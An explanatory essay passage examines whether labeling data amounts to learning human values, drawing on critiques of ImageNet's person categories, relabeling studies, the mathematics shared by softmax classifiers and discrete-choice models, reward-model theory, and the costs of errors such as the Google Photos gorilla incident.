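An essay and an art project made the person categories widely known. In the essay, *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen divide a training set into three layers: the system of categories, the individual categories, and the labeled pictures. They argue that all three are political. Someone decides that "loser" is a kind of person, that losers share a visible trait, and that a particular child in sunglasses is one. They compare the last two judgments to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They also argue that deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones can't fix the problem, because there is no neutral way to sort people.

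To illustrate this, Crawford and Paglen built *ImageNet Roulette*, a website with a classifier trained only on the person categories. Visitors uploaded a photograph of themselves, and the site returned the label the classifier assigned to their face. Some of the results were insulting, as the two intended. This was good evidence that a model trained on such labels will reproduce them, but not that other systems were doing so. The essay acknowledges that people typically used ImageNet to recognize objects.

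Michael Lyons attacked the project on other grounds in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) and a follow-up article in 2021. Lyons co-created JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions, which Crawford and Paglen use as an example before turning to ImageNet. According to Lyons, Crawford and Paglen exhibited the JAFFE photographs without asking permission, though they criticize ImageNet's creators for taking people's pictures without consent. He also accused them of misdescribing JAFFE, which its creators had designed for a study of how people perceive faces.

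The complaint about consent concerns the critics' conduct and doesn't affect their argument about ImageNet's labels. The complaint about JAFFE matters more here. Crawford and Paglen infer from JAFFE's categories that its creators assumed a fixed relationship between a person's expression and true emotional state. But someone can photograph posed expressions to study how viewers read them without believing that a face reveals what a person feels. Inferring people's beliefs from a finished set of labels without knowing what the labels were for is risky, both for essayists and for machines that learn from labels.

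The most shocking examples in Crawford and Paglen's essay have no counterpart in the 1,000 challenge categories, which most researchers used and which made ImageNet famous. Crawford and Paglen write that this subset left out the "Person" category. Yang and colleagues count three person categories in it, but none is an insult or a judgment of someone's character.

The broader claim that choices shape every layer does apply, though in a milder form. The choice of dog breeds is one example, but the choice of pictures probably matters more. Yang and colleagues cite studies showing that most of the challenge's pictures come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them perform poorly on pictures from elsewhere. Another study they cite found that such models make some mistakes that fit racial stereotypes. "Bridegroom" is an inoffensive label, but its pictures still show some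 cultures' weddings more than others. All of this could happen without any worker expressing a prejudice or making a mistake.

### Relabeling the pictures

Other researchers have asked the narrower question of whether the labels are correct. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel 31,250 ImageNet challenge pictures from 625 categories. The annotators could give each picture as many of the 1,000 labels as applied, or none.

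| Valid labels in the picture | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| One | 57.8% |
| Several | 37.9% |
| None | 4.3% |

In about 9.5% of the pictures, the annotators found at least one valid label but rejected the original one. The team had left out most wild animals because they are hard to identify. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, extended the work to all 50,000 pictures in the challenge's validation set, which researchers use to test models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures had several valid labels, and 3.8% had none.

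These percentages depend on new judgments. Earlier relabeling projects had found several valid labels in only 11% to 22% of pictures. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to mark every object they could find, but the results depended on how far each person zoomed in, so they told them to mark only objects that stood out at first glance. They also had to decide how to treat a toy gun or a face in a mirror. All seven annotators had European backgrounds, and the researchers warn that they may have missed cultural nuances in categories such as "abaya".

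Careful relabeling does not settle every case either. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabeling with the one by Beyer and colleagues and found that, for 86% of pictures, the two agree on whether the original label is right. That is decent agreement, but it leaves thousands of pictures in dispute, even though the labels only name objects.

### Which models gained from better labels?

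Kisel and colleagues tested 13 models on both the old and the new labels. With the new labels, an answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label. The models fall into three broad groups: supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, image-text models trained to match pictures with text, and multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The table shows six of the 13. Its last column, derived from the paper's figures, gives the approximate share of rejected original labels that each model repeated.

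| Model | Type | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | Change in points | Rejected labels repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | Multimodal language model | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 | 38% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Image-text model | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 | 48% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Supervised classifier | 85.3% | 86.5% | +1.3 | 55% |
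| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised classifier | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.7 | 58% |
| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 | 61% |

Supervised models gained least from the corrected labels, and Kisel and colleagues conclude that models benefit less the more they rely on the training data. Supervised models may have learned ImageNet's labeling habits along with its objects, which would explain this result, but other explanations are possible.

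Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct when a picture had no valid label, which gave automatic points to models that had disagreed with the original label. This made little difference. Volkov and colleagues left those pictures out and found the same pattern, with a gain of 5.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for EVA-02.

EVA-02's score stayed flat under the new labels because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It gained credit on about 5.7% of the pictures and lost it on about 5.8%, where it had given the original label and the new annotators rejected that label. EVA-02 also had less room to improve, since it already matched 90% of the old labels, but that isn't why its score stayed flat.

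A model's repeating a wrong label does not prove a habit, because some objects look alike. Volkov and colleagues found a sidewinder labeled as a Saharan horned viper in ImageNet, and most people could not tell these snakes apart. A fairer test compares models that are equally good at recognizing objects. EfficientNetV2-XL and the largest SigLIP 2 have almost the same accuracy on single-label pictures whose original label the annotators accepted (92.7% and 92.6%). But EfficientNetV2-XL repeated 55% of the labels the annotators rejected, while SigLIP 2 repeated 48%.

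That gap is only about 200 of the 31,250 pictures. Part of it may come from the relabeling itself, because the annotators could see a model's suggestions while they worked. In the full relabeling, the suggestions initially came from OpenCLIP, an image-text model like SigLIP 2, and may have nudged the annotators toward answers that such models tend to give. The gains in accuracy are therefore fairly weak evidence of learned habits.

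### Did the models learn ImageNet's habits?

Beyer and colleagues ran a more direct test. When a picture contains several objects, ImageNet's label names only one of them. If nothing in the picture indicated which one, a model could do no better than pick a valid label at random. In the category "desktop computer", most pictures also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so random picking would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two of the strongest models then available matched it 71% of the time. Across 253 categories with this kind of ambiguity, the best models beat random picking overall, and Beyer and colleagues concluded that they were exploiting biases in the labeling.

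A model could also beat random picking by naming the main object, but Tsipras and colleagues' results suggest that this does not fully explain models' success. They asked people to choose the main object in 2,156 pictures that contained several. In 650 of them, most people chose something other than ImageNet's label. Models still predicted ImageNet's label for these pictures much more often than chance. For example, in pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people tend to see a military uniform as the main object, but models predict "pickelhaube". The models have probably learned that uniforms often appear in pictures with that label, while the helmet is rare in pictures labeled "military uniform".

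Supervised models learned some of ImageNet's quirks, but they did not simply copy its labels. Guo looked at the 1,892 validation pictures for which none of 66 supervised classifiers predicted the ImageNet label. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabeling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. The classifiers had learned what the objects look like from mostly correct labels, and predicted something else when a label did not fit. Beyer and colleagues likewise found that when a recent model's prediction differed from the ImageNet label and only one of them was right, it was usually the prediction.

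These findings are compatible. If a worker clicks on the wrong picture by accident, nothing in the picture predicts the mistake, and training on many examples mostly averages such mistakes out. A search for "pickelhaube", however, produces the same kind of picture every time, so a model can learn the pattern. Guo's figures imply that for about four-fifths of the wrong labels, at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong answer as ImageNet.

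Different labels can weaken the habits. In *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) used software to find and label separate objects in all 1.28 million training pictures. More than 20% of the pictures received several confident labels. When tested against Beyer and colleagues' human-checked labels, models trained on the new labels scored up to 2 points higher than models trained on the original ones.

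The pickelhaube pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to infer human values from labels. Someone typed "pickelhaube" into a search engine, and workers confirmed that the pictures contained one. No worker chose between the helmet and the uniform. A system that treated ImageNet as a record of what people find important would wrongly infer that they care more about the helmet than the uniform. To avoid this mistake, it would need information about how the labels were produced, which the labels don't contain.

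## Is fitting a classifier the same mathematics as inferring preferences?

Economists and psychologists infer people's preferences from their choices, and one of their standard formulas is also the final step in most modern image classifiers. Developers use a two-option version of it to train reward models. If shared mathematics were enough to make labeling a form of value learning, training a cat detector would count as value learning just as much as training a reward model.

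### One formula for animals and dishes

An image classifier starts by giving every possible label a score, which can be any number. It then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Programmers call this function softmax. Suppose a classifier gives a picture scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

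Now suppose that the options are pizza, soup and salad, and that the numbers 2, 1 and 0 are a diner's utilities for them. Economists would often predict what the diner will order with the multinomial logit model. It uses the same formula, softmax, so it gives pizza a probability of 0.665, soup 0.245 and salad 0.090. *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Softmax Regression*, traces softmax to the social scientist R. Duncan Luce, who introduced it in 1959 for models of choice.

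Luce assumed that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available, so pizza is 2.72 times as likely as soup whether or not the menu includes salad. The economist Daniel McFadden later connected the formula to utility. He assumed that diners always order the dish with the highest utility, but that part of this utility depends on things the researcher can't see, such as what they had for lunch. If the unseen parts are independent and follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities of the orders follow softmax exactly.

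The fitting procedure is the same too. An economist looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Classifier training minimizes cross-entropy, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the observed labels. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the two methods yield the same numbers. Mao shows this in *Classification and Discrete Choice Models*, a lecture that teaches both subjects together.

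In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the annotator's label is "cat" and 2.41 if it is "rabbit". After a "cat" label, training raises the score for "cat" in proportion to 0.335 (1 minus 0.665) and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090. An order for pizza would change the three utilities by the same amounts.

Economists usually include facts about the person choosing, such as income, in the formula, but programmers typically give an image classifier only the picture. The classifier can learn that "cat" is the usual answer without learning anything about who disagrees.

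Economists also want to predict how choices change when the menu does, which the softmax formula can get wrong. Suppose half of all diners order pizza and half order soup, and the cook adds a second soup indistinguishable from the first. Softmax predicts that each dish will now get a third of the orders. More likely, half the diners would still order pizza and the rest would be split between the two soups. A classifier with a fixed list of labels doesn't have to predict the effect of such changes, so it can be very accurate even if its scores would be poor utilities for any other list.

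### Comparing two answers

With only two options, softmax becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that annotators prefer A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If they prefer A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

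| How often annotators prefer A | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The score gaps add up, so the model can be tested. If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, they should prefer A to C 90% of the time. But real people could prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone, and giving each option a single score cannot represent that cycle.

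Training a reward model this way amounts to training a classifier with two labels, "first" and "second", again with cross-entropy as the penalty. The main practical difference is that a cat detector produces a separate score for each label, while a reward model takes one answer at a time and produces one score. Developers can therefore apply the reward model to answers that no annotator has seen, including those a language model writes while it is being trained to score well.

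A reward model is a better candidate for value learning than a cat detector. The difference must come from what annotators are choosing between and why, not from the formula.

### Writing a label as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a general way to interpret human feedback, which is to treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed them. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot should infer that this person would rather it stop where it is than finish its plan.

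To use the method, a designer specifies the set of options, which Jeon and colleagues call C, and a "grounding function", ψ, which connects each option to something the robot could do. The probability that a person picks option c is then

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward the person wants the robot to pursue and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best one. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that people's choices come within a certain distance of the best reward on average, and are otherwise as random as possible.

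The formula could also supply the probabilities that the designers of Dewey's value learner have to specify. In the example of the restored comment, with β = 1, the 80% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.39 in favor of restoring the comment under the first candidate goal, and the 20% corresponds to a gap of the same size against restoring it under the second.

An ordinary label fits this form. The options are the labels on the list, and choosing "cat" makes the program file the picture under "cat". The reward is how well that outcome suits the annotator. If β is 1, the formula is the softmax classifier again, with rewards in place of scores. A label can be more informative than a comparison between two options. If the annotator is perfectly reliable, choosing "cat" from a list of 1,000 labels shows that it is at least as good as each of the other 999, while a comparison shows this for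 only one alternative.

Jeon and colleagues model praise and punishment in a similar way, and their approach could also work for yes-or-no labels. They treat punishing a robot as choosing the behavior the person expected over what the robot did, and praising it as the reverse.

But the labels do not determine the grounding function. Suppose a crowd worker says that a Wikipedia comment contains a personal attack. One designer could connect "yes" with a database recording the comment as an attack, and would infer a reward for accurate records. Another could connect the same answer with removing the comment, and would infer that the worker wants it gone. Both would use the same data and training procedure. The worker may support free speech on talk pages and have said yes only because the comment was an attack.

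The first grounding is harmless as long as the program only labels things. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell described supervised learning as a "goal specification language" that works well for labeling images. A dataset does specify a program's task, but it is less clear what the same dataset specifies when the program can do something other than label.

The designer can also be wrong about which options people were choosing among. Jeon and colleagues warn that this may happen when nobody shows people an explicit list, leading the designer to infer the wrong reward. For example, the workers who judged ImageNet's "pickelhaube" pictures chose whether to accept or reject each picture, rather than choosing among 1,000 labels.

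### What the probabilities leave open

Even with the right options and the right grounding, several different sets of values can produce the same probabilities. For example, adding 100 to scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives 102, 101 and 100, but the probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because the extra factor of e^100 cancels when softmax divides by the total. So we can't tell from a diner's orders whether they like every dish on the menu or dislike them all and dislike pizza the least.

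In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider this kind of ambiguity unproblematic, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how people rank the options. That is true when the constant is the same for every request, but a reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same request, so each request could have its own constant without affecting the fit. The comparisons then don't establish whether the best answer to one request is better than the worst answer to another, or whether giving no answer would be better than both answers in a pair. Annotators would need a further option, such as "neither is acceptable", to settle that.

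The size of a preference is also ambiguous, because β and the reward appear only as a product. If annotators prefer A 75% of the time, β times the reward gap is 1.10. The gap could be 1.10 with β = 1 or 11 with β = 0.1, so annotators may have a weak preference and answer carefully, or a strong one and answer carelessly.

A probability of 0.665 has at least three possible explanations:

- A single annotator is unsure what a blurry picture shows, and would say "cat" about two times in three.
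- A crowd is divided. About two-thirds of its members would always say "cat", and the rest would always say something else.
- People know exactly what the options are and mildly prefer one, as a diner might order pizza on two visits out of three.

Cross-entropy is the same for all three, but researchers could distinguish them by collecting more data. If they asked everyone twice, each person in the divided crowd would give the same answer both times. The unsure annotator and the diner with a mild preference would each repeat their answer only about 51% of the time, if their two answers were independent. A sharper photograph should then separate these two, because it would help the unsure annotator but wouldn't make the diner's preference stronger. Researchers can't run these tests with a dataset that keeps only one label for each picture.

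Part of a classifier's score may be unrelated to preference. For example, an annotator might tend to click whichever label comes first on the screen. Choice models can include a separate term for this kind of bias. In one version, people with no time to think choose by the bias alone, and their preferences matter more the longer they have to decide. Comparing rushed answers with unhurried ones could therefore help separate habit from preference, but a classifier trained only on the final labels combines both in one score.

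### Separating values from mistakes

People also make mistakes, which are harder to handle than a missing constant. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behavior and includes all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behavior no matter what the person wants.

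Suppose an annotator labels hostile comments as toxic but gives the same label to friendly swearing. All of these explanations fit the labels perfectly:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator acts on it |
|---|---|
| To flag hostile comments | Fairly well, but mistakes friendly swearing for hostility |
| To give exactly these labels | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | Gives these labels regardless |
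| To avoid giving these labels | Fails every single time |

Softmax cannot rule out the last explanation, though it sounds absurd. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do rewards of −2, −1 and 0 with β = −1. An annotator who has the opposite preferences and reliably picks what they like least is therefore indistinguishable from one who picks what they like most. People who fit choice models assume that β is positive, an assumption so natural that it is easy to overlook.

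Rohin Shah agreed with the interviewer on AXRP (2020) that behavior alone cannot distinguish someone who perfectly optimizes for a set of values from someone who holds the opposite values and always does the worst thing by them. Shah added that if a program only learns to match human behavior, with no further assumptions, the values it extracts are basically "nonsense".

More labels would not solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already predicts the person's behavior perfectly, so more observation would teach it nothing. Likewise, even if a classifier were 100% accurate on every possible comment, all the explanations in the table would still be possible.

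A machine that infers people's preferences without assuming anything about how rational they are could do serious harm when it acts on what it infers. For any plan it follows, some reward function fits their behavior and makes the plan at least half as bad as the worst possible plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that we can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. The second and third explanations in the table are very short because they add almost nothing to a description of the behavior itself. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify both what the annotator wants and how they go wrong. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length.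 A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favor the useless explanations and could not rule out the reversed one.

This part of the argument is less certain than the one-line proof because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the claim is false in some contrived languages and argue only that it holds in reasonable ones, but there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

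The forum writer John_Maxwell also objected, in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, that keeping preferences separate can make a description shorter. When two hockey teams switch ends after the first period, an observer who knows that each team wants to score in the other's goal has to change only one detail, while an observer with a list of movements has to rewrite the whole list. Armstrong replied that the most compact way to divide up a mind may not make preferences a separate part. People find that division easy because they already have a theory of how other minds work, and a machine may not share it. Armstrong thought the question was worth investigating empirically.

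John_Maxwell's objection seems stronger for a machine that must predict people's behavior in many new situations than for a classifier that labels comments. A comment classifier's data rarely includes an annotator changing plans, so representing the annotator's goals separately helps it very little.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning values requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, not that it is impossible. Nobody can deduce these assumptions from behavior alone. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about when someone has acted irrationally. Language models may learn some of them from human writing, in which people often explain each other's mistakes. Those assumptions would then come from the text rather than the labels.

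### Can supervised learning skip the problem?

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes the difficulty as dividing human behavior into "beliefs and planning" and "values", with no clear way to do it. A commenter on the review accepted that this affects inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people act and infers the reward they are pursuing, but questioned whether it affects supervised learning at all. The commenter's reason was that a classifier only has to reproduce people's judgments, so it does not need a theory of which ones were mistakes.

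The commenter also argued that treating a value as a mistake could be terrible, while treating a mistake as a value seems much safer. A machine making the first error might watch a mother care for a disabled child, decide that her real goal is to spread her genes and that she is pursuing it badly, and "help" by diverting resources away from the child. A machine that treated everything a person does as an expression of their values would be something like a digital copy of that person, including their stupid mistakes. It might be unable to compete with other AI systems, but the commenter did not think it would be misaligned in the usual sense.

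The reply accepted much of this and quoted the review's point that a machine given only human demonstrations of a task has to detect the mistakes in them to outperform people. Both supervised learning and inverse reinforcement learning can match human performance without doing so. The reply added that writers who consider value learning hard are mostly worried about superhuman performance, which competition will presumably push developers to seek. The commenter had also noted that developers might be tempted to count more and more human behavior as error, because the resulting system would act more rationally, even if it represented human values less faithfully.

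Copying people is not obviously safe either. According to the review, researchers disagree about this, partly because people may be unsafe themselves and partly because perfect imitation may be too hard.

Supervised learning can still lead to better-than-human results because people are often better at recognizing a good outcome than at producing one. A model could learn to evaluate outcomes as well as people do, and a second system could then search for outcomes that the model rates highly. This is plausible according to the reply, and it is essentially the plan behind reward models. The second system could outperform people at the task, but its standard of success would still be human evaluation, including people's mistakes.

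Classifiers can correct some human mistakes without any theory of human error, as they did with some of ImageNet's wrong labels. If each annotator has a 70% chance of labeling a comment correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time. A classifier that learns from thousands of similar comments can do even better. Softmax suits such mistakes because it treats them as random scatter around the best answer. But if each annotator has a 70% chance of misreading the same kind of joke, a majority of five will be wrong about 84% of the time, and more data will make the classifier more confident in the misreading.

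John_Maxwell and another forum writer, johnswentworth, later discussed what a classifier learns when it fits labels like these. Johnswentworth pointed out that "koala" is not the same concept as "the process that leads people to label something a koala", and argued that a powerful enough system would predict the labels better by modeling the process. John_Maxwell answered that if a model of the concept and a model of the process both classify every koala correctly, they get equal scores, so training doesn't favor either.

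With flawless labels, cross-entropy scores a model that has learned what a koala is the same as one that has learned what annotators call a koala. But if annotators regularly mistake another animal for a koala, cross-entropy favors the second model. The first might give their label a probability of 0.01, for a penalty of 4.6 on every such picture, while the second might give it 0.99, for a penalty of 0.01.

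## Where do the costs of different mistakes come from?

Suppose an annotator labels a picture "cat" and a classifier gives that label a probability of 0.2. The cross-entropy penalty is 1.6, whether the other 0.8 goes to "dog" or to "fire truck". The label identifies the right answer but doesn't show how bad each wrong answer would be.

People often need to know how bad each kind of mistake is before they can act on a prediction. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays. Finding pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have it (a false positive) is an inconvenience, but missing it in a patient who does (a false negative) can be fatal.

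### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that a patient has pneumonia, and let c_FP and c_FN be the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. If a doctor treats the patient, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP, because treatment is a mistake only if the patient doesn't have pneumonia. If the doctor does nothing, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

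p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Autor and colleagues consider a false negative that is 99 times as bad as a false positive, which gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The doctor should then treat many people who almost certainly don't have pneumonia. For example, among 1,000 patients who each have a 2% chance of it, treating everyone produces about 980 false positives, while treating no one misses about 20 cases, which is as bad as 1,980 false positives.

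The 75% threshold in the earlier example of the annotator and the dog comes from the same formula.

More labeled X-rays would make p more accurate, but you couldn't learn from them how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. The threshold is 1% if a missed case is 99 times as bad, and 10% if it is only 9 times as bad. Two doctors could label every X-ray identically and still disagree about whom to treat because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

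### Can scientists leave the costs to someone else?

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem since the 1950s. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be, and that scientists therefore have to make value judgments to do science at all.

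Rudner thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that testing the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

A well-known reply is that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis has a probability of 98%, and other people can decide whether that is high enough for their purposes. This is practical because the same hypothesis may matter to people who would lose very different amounts if it were false, and no single threshold would suit them all.

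Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Some later philosophers also think scientists should take responsibility for the consequences of error. The paper *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas's view that scientists should weigh the potential social and ethical consequences and "set burdens of proof accordingly". Philosophers still disagree about whether the reply succeeds.

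Classifiers seem well suited to the reply, since most already produce probabilities. A hospital can apply its own threshold to the probability of pneumonia. But many programs show users only the most probable label. With two labels, that amounts to a 50% threshold, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad, and the programmers may never have considered whether they are.

### The Google Photos mistake

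In 2015 Google released an app that automatically labeled its users' photographs. Soon afterward, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labeled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas", a word long used as a racist insult. A Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, told Alciné that this was "100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

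In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) connects the incident to the costs of errors. He argues that treating all errors as equal is an assumption about values, even if it looks neutral. It implies that calling a person a gorilla is no worse than mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier, which hardly anyone believes.

Replacing that assumption takes a lot of work. A classifier with 1,000 labels can mistake each label for any of the other 999, so it can make 999,000 kinds of error. Someone who spent ten seconds choosing a cost for each would need more than a year of full-time work.

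One shortcut would be to base the costs on how similar two categories are. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) point out that people find some errors baffling, such as calling a dog an airplane, and propose using people's sense of which categories are close in meaning to make such errors rarer. This could help with trust, but similarity is a poor guide to harm. Calling a dog an airplane insults no one, while calling a person a gorilla is less strange but is one of the most hurtful errors. A cost based on biological similarity would make that error look minor, because people and gorillas are both primates.

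Russell's criticism applies more directly to choosing the most probable label than to cross-entropy. A model minimizes average cross-entropy by reporting the true probabilities, which people can then combine with any costs they like. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for "gorilla", 0.4 for "person" and 0.1 for "dog", and that calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000 while every other mistake costs 1. The expected cost of answering "gorilla" is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1 = 400.1, and the expected cost of answering "person" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, so "person" is the better answer even though "gorilla" is more probable.

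In *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023), two former Google employees gave a different explanation. They said that the company had not put enough photographs of Black people in the training data, and that too few employees had tested the feature before its release. Another former employee, who provided no public evidence, has said that the training data did include people of all races and that the system also labeled some white people as dogs and seals. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, AlgorithmWatch notes that nobody can identify the precise causes of errors like these without an independent audit.

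Unrepresentative data and treating all mistakes as equally costly could both have contributed to the error. The training data affects how often a classifier confuses a person with an animal, and the costs affect what it should do when it is unsure. Better data would probably have made the error rarer. But even a balanced collection of correctly labeled photographs would not show that labeling a person "gorilla" is far more harmful than labeling them "seal", because that depends on the history of racism, which isn't in the labels.

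Google responded by stopping the app from labeling anything as a gorilla. When The New York Times tested the app eight years later with 44 images, the app could find cats and kangaroos but not gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons or monkeys. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who had worked with the Photos team, agreed with the decision and noted that even very rare errors will happen to someone when there are billions of users.

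The threshold formula shows why Google might reasonably block a label altogether. If calling a person a gorilla is a million times as bad as failing to label a gorilla, the app should use the label only when it is more than 99.9999% likely to be correct. Few classifiers can reliably be that certain. People at Google judged how bad the mistake was after seeing the public reaction, rather than learning it from labeled photographs.

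### Adding the costs during training or afterward

Once people have chosen the costs, engineers can use them at two stages. They often include them in training, for example by multiplying the penalty on every pneumonia X-ray by 99. Experiments by Autor and colleagues contradict the belief behind this practice, which they call the "aligned learning premise". The premise is that a model should be trained on what people actually care about.

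They compared this method, weighted training, with neutral training followed by an adjustment. In the neutral version, the model trains with ordinary cross-entropy. A program then multiplies each label's probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two labels, and weights of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on the other label, a 1% probability of pneumonia becomes 50%, because 99 × 0.01 equals 1 × 0.99. Choosing the more probable label after this adjustment is therefore the same as using the 1% threshold.

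The researchers tested both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. In each test, they gave one category 99 times the weight of any other, trained each version five times, and measured the average weighted penalty on new images. Weighted training should have had an advantage, since this is the penalty it minimizes.

| Category with 99 times the weight | Penalty, weighted training | Penalty, neutral training with later adjustment | Reduction in penalty | Improvement in final decisions |
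|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Neutral training with a later adjustment had a lower average penalty in every case. For every category except infiltration, its worst run was better than the best run of weighted training. The last column shows how much the final choice of label improved, judged by the same weights. These gains are smaller, and two of the lung and heart conditions had none, because a more accurate probability changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the decision threshold.

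The costs of different mistakes still have to be included at some stage. When Autor and colleagues left out the adjustment, neutral training did worse than weighted training, as measured by the weighted penalty.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that training shapes both what the model learns from the images and how it chooses an answer given what it has learned. Weighting pneumonia by 99 rightly makes the model lean toward the safer answer, but it can also weaken the pressure to learn from the images.

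With these weights, the best prediction for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for a patient with a 90% chance it is 99.9%. Very different patients get similar predictions, so telling them apart does little to lower the penalty. Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and a feature splits the group into two equal halves with rates of 80% and 20%. Using that feature reduces the average penalty by 28% under ordinary cross-entropy but by only about 15% with the weights, so the weighted model is less likely to learn it.

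This explanation is less certain than the experimental result, because the theory alone doesn't show that weighted training had to do worse on pneumonia. As Autor and colleagues acknowledge, weighting can strengthen the pressure to learn when probabilities are extreme. For example, if a group has a pneumonia rate of 1%, splitting it into equal groups with rates of 0.2% and 1.8% reduces the penalty by about 15% with the weights and only 7% without them. Such distinctions could be common, since pneumonia appears in just 0.3% of the training X-rays, and they matter most near a 1% threshold.

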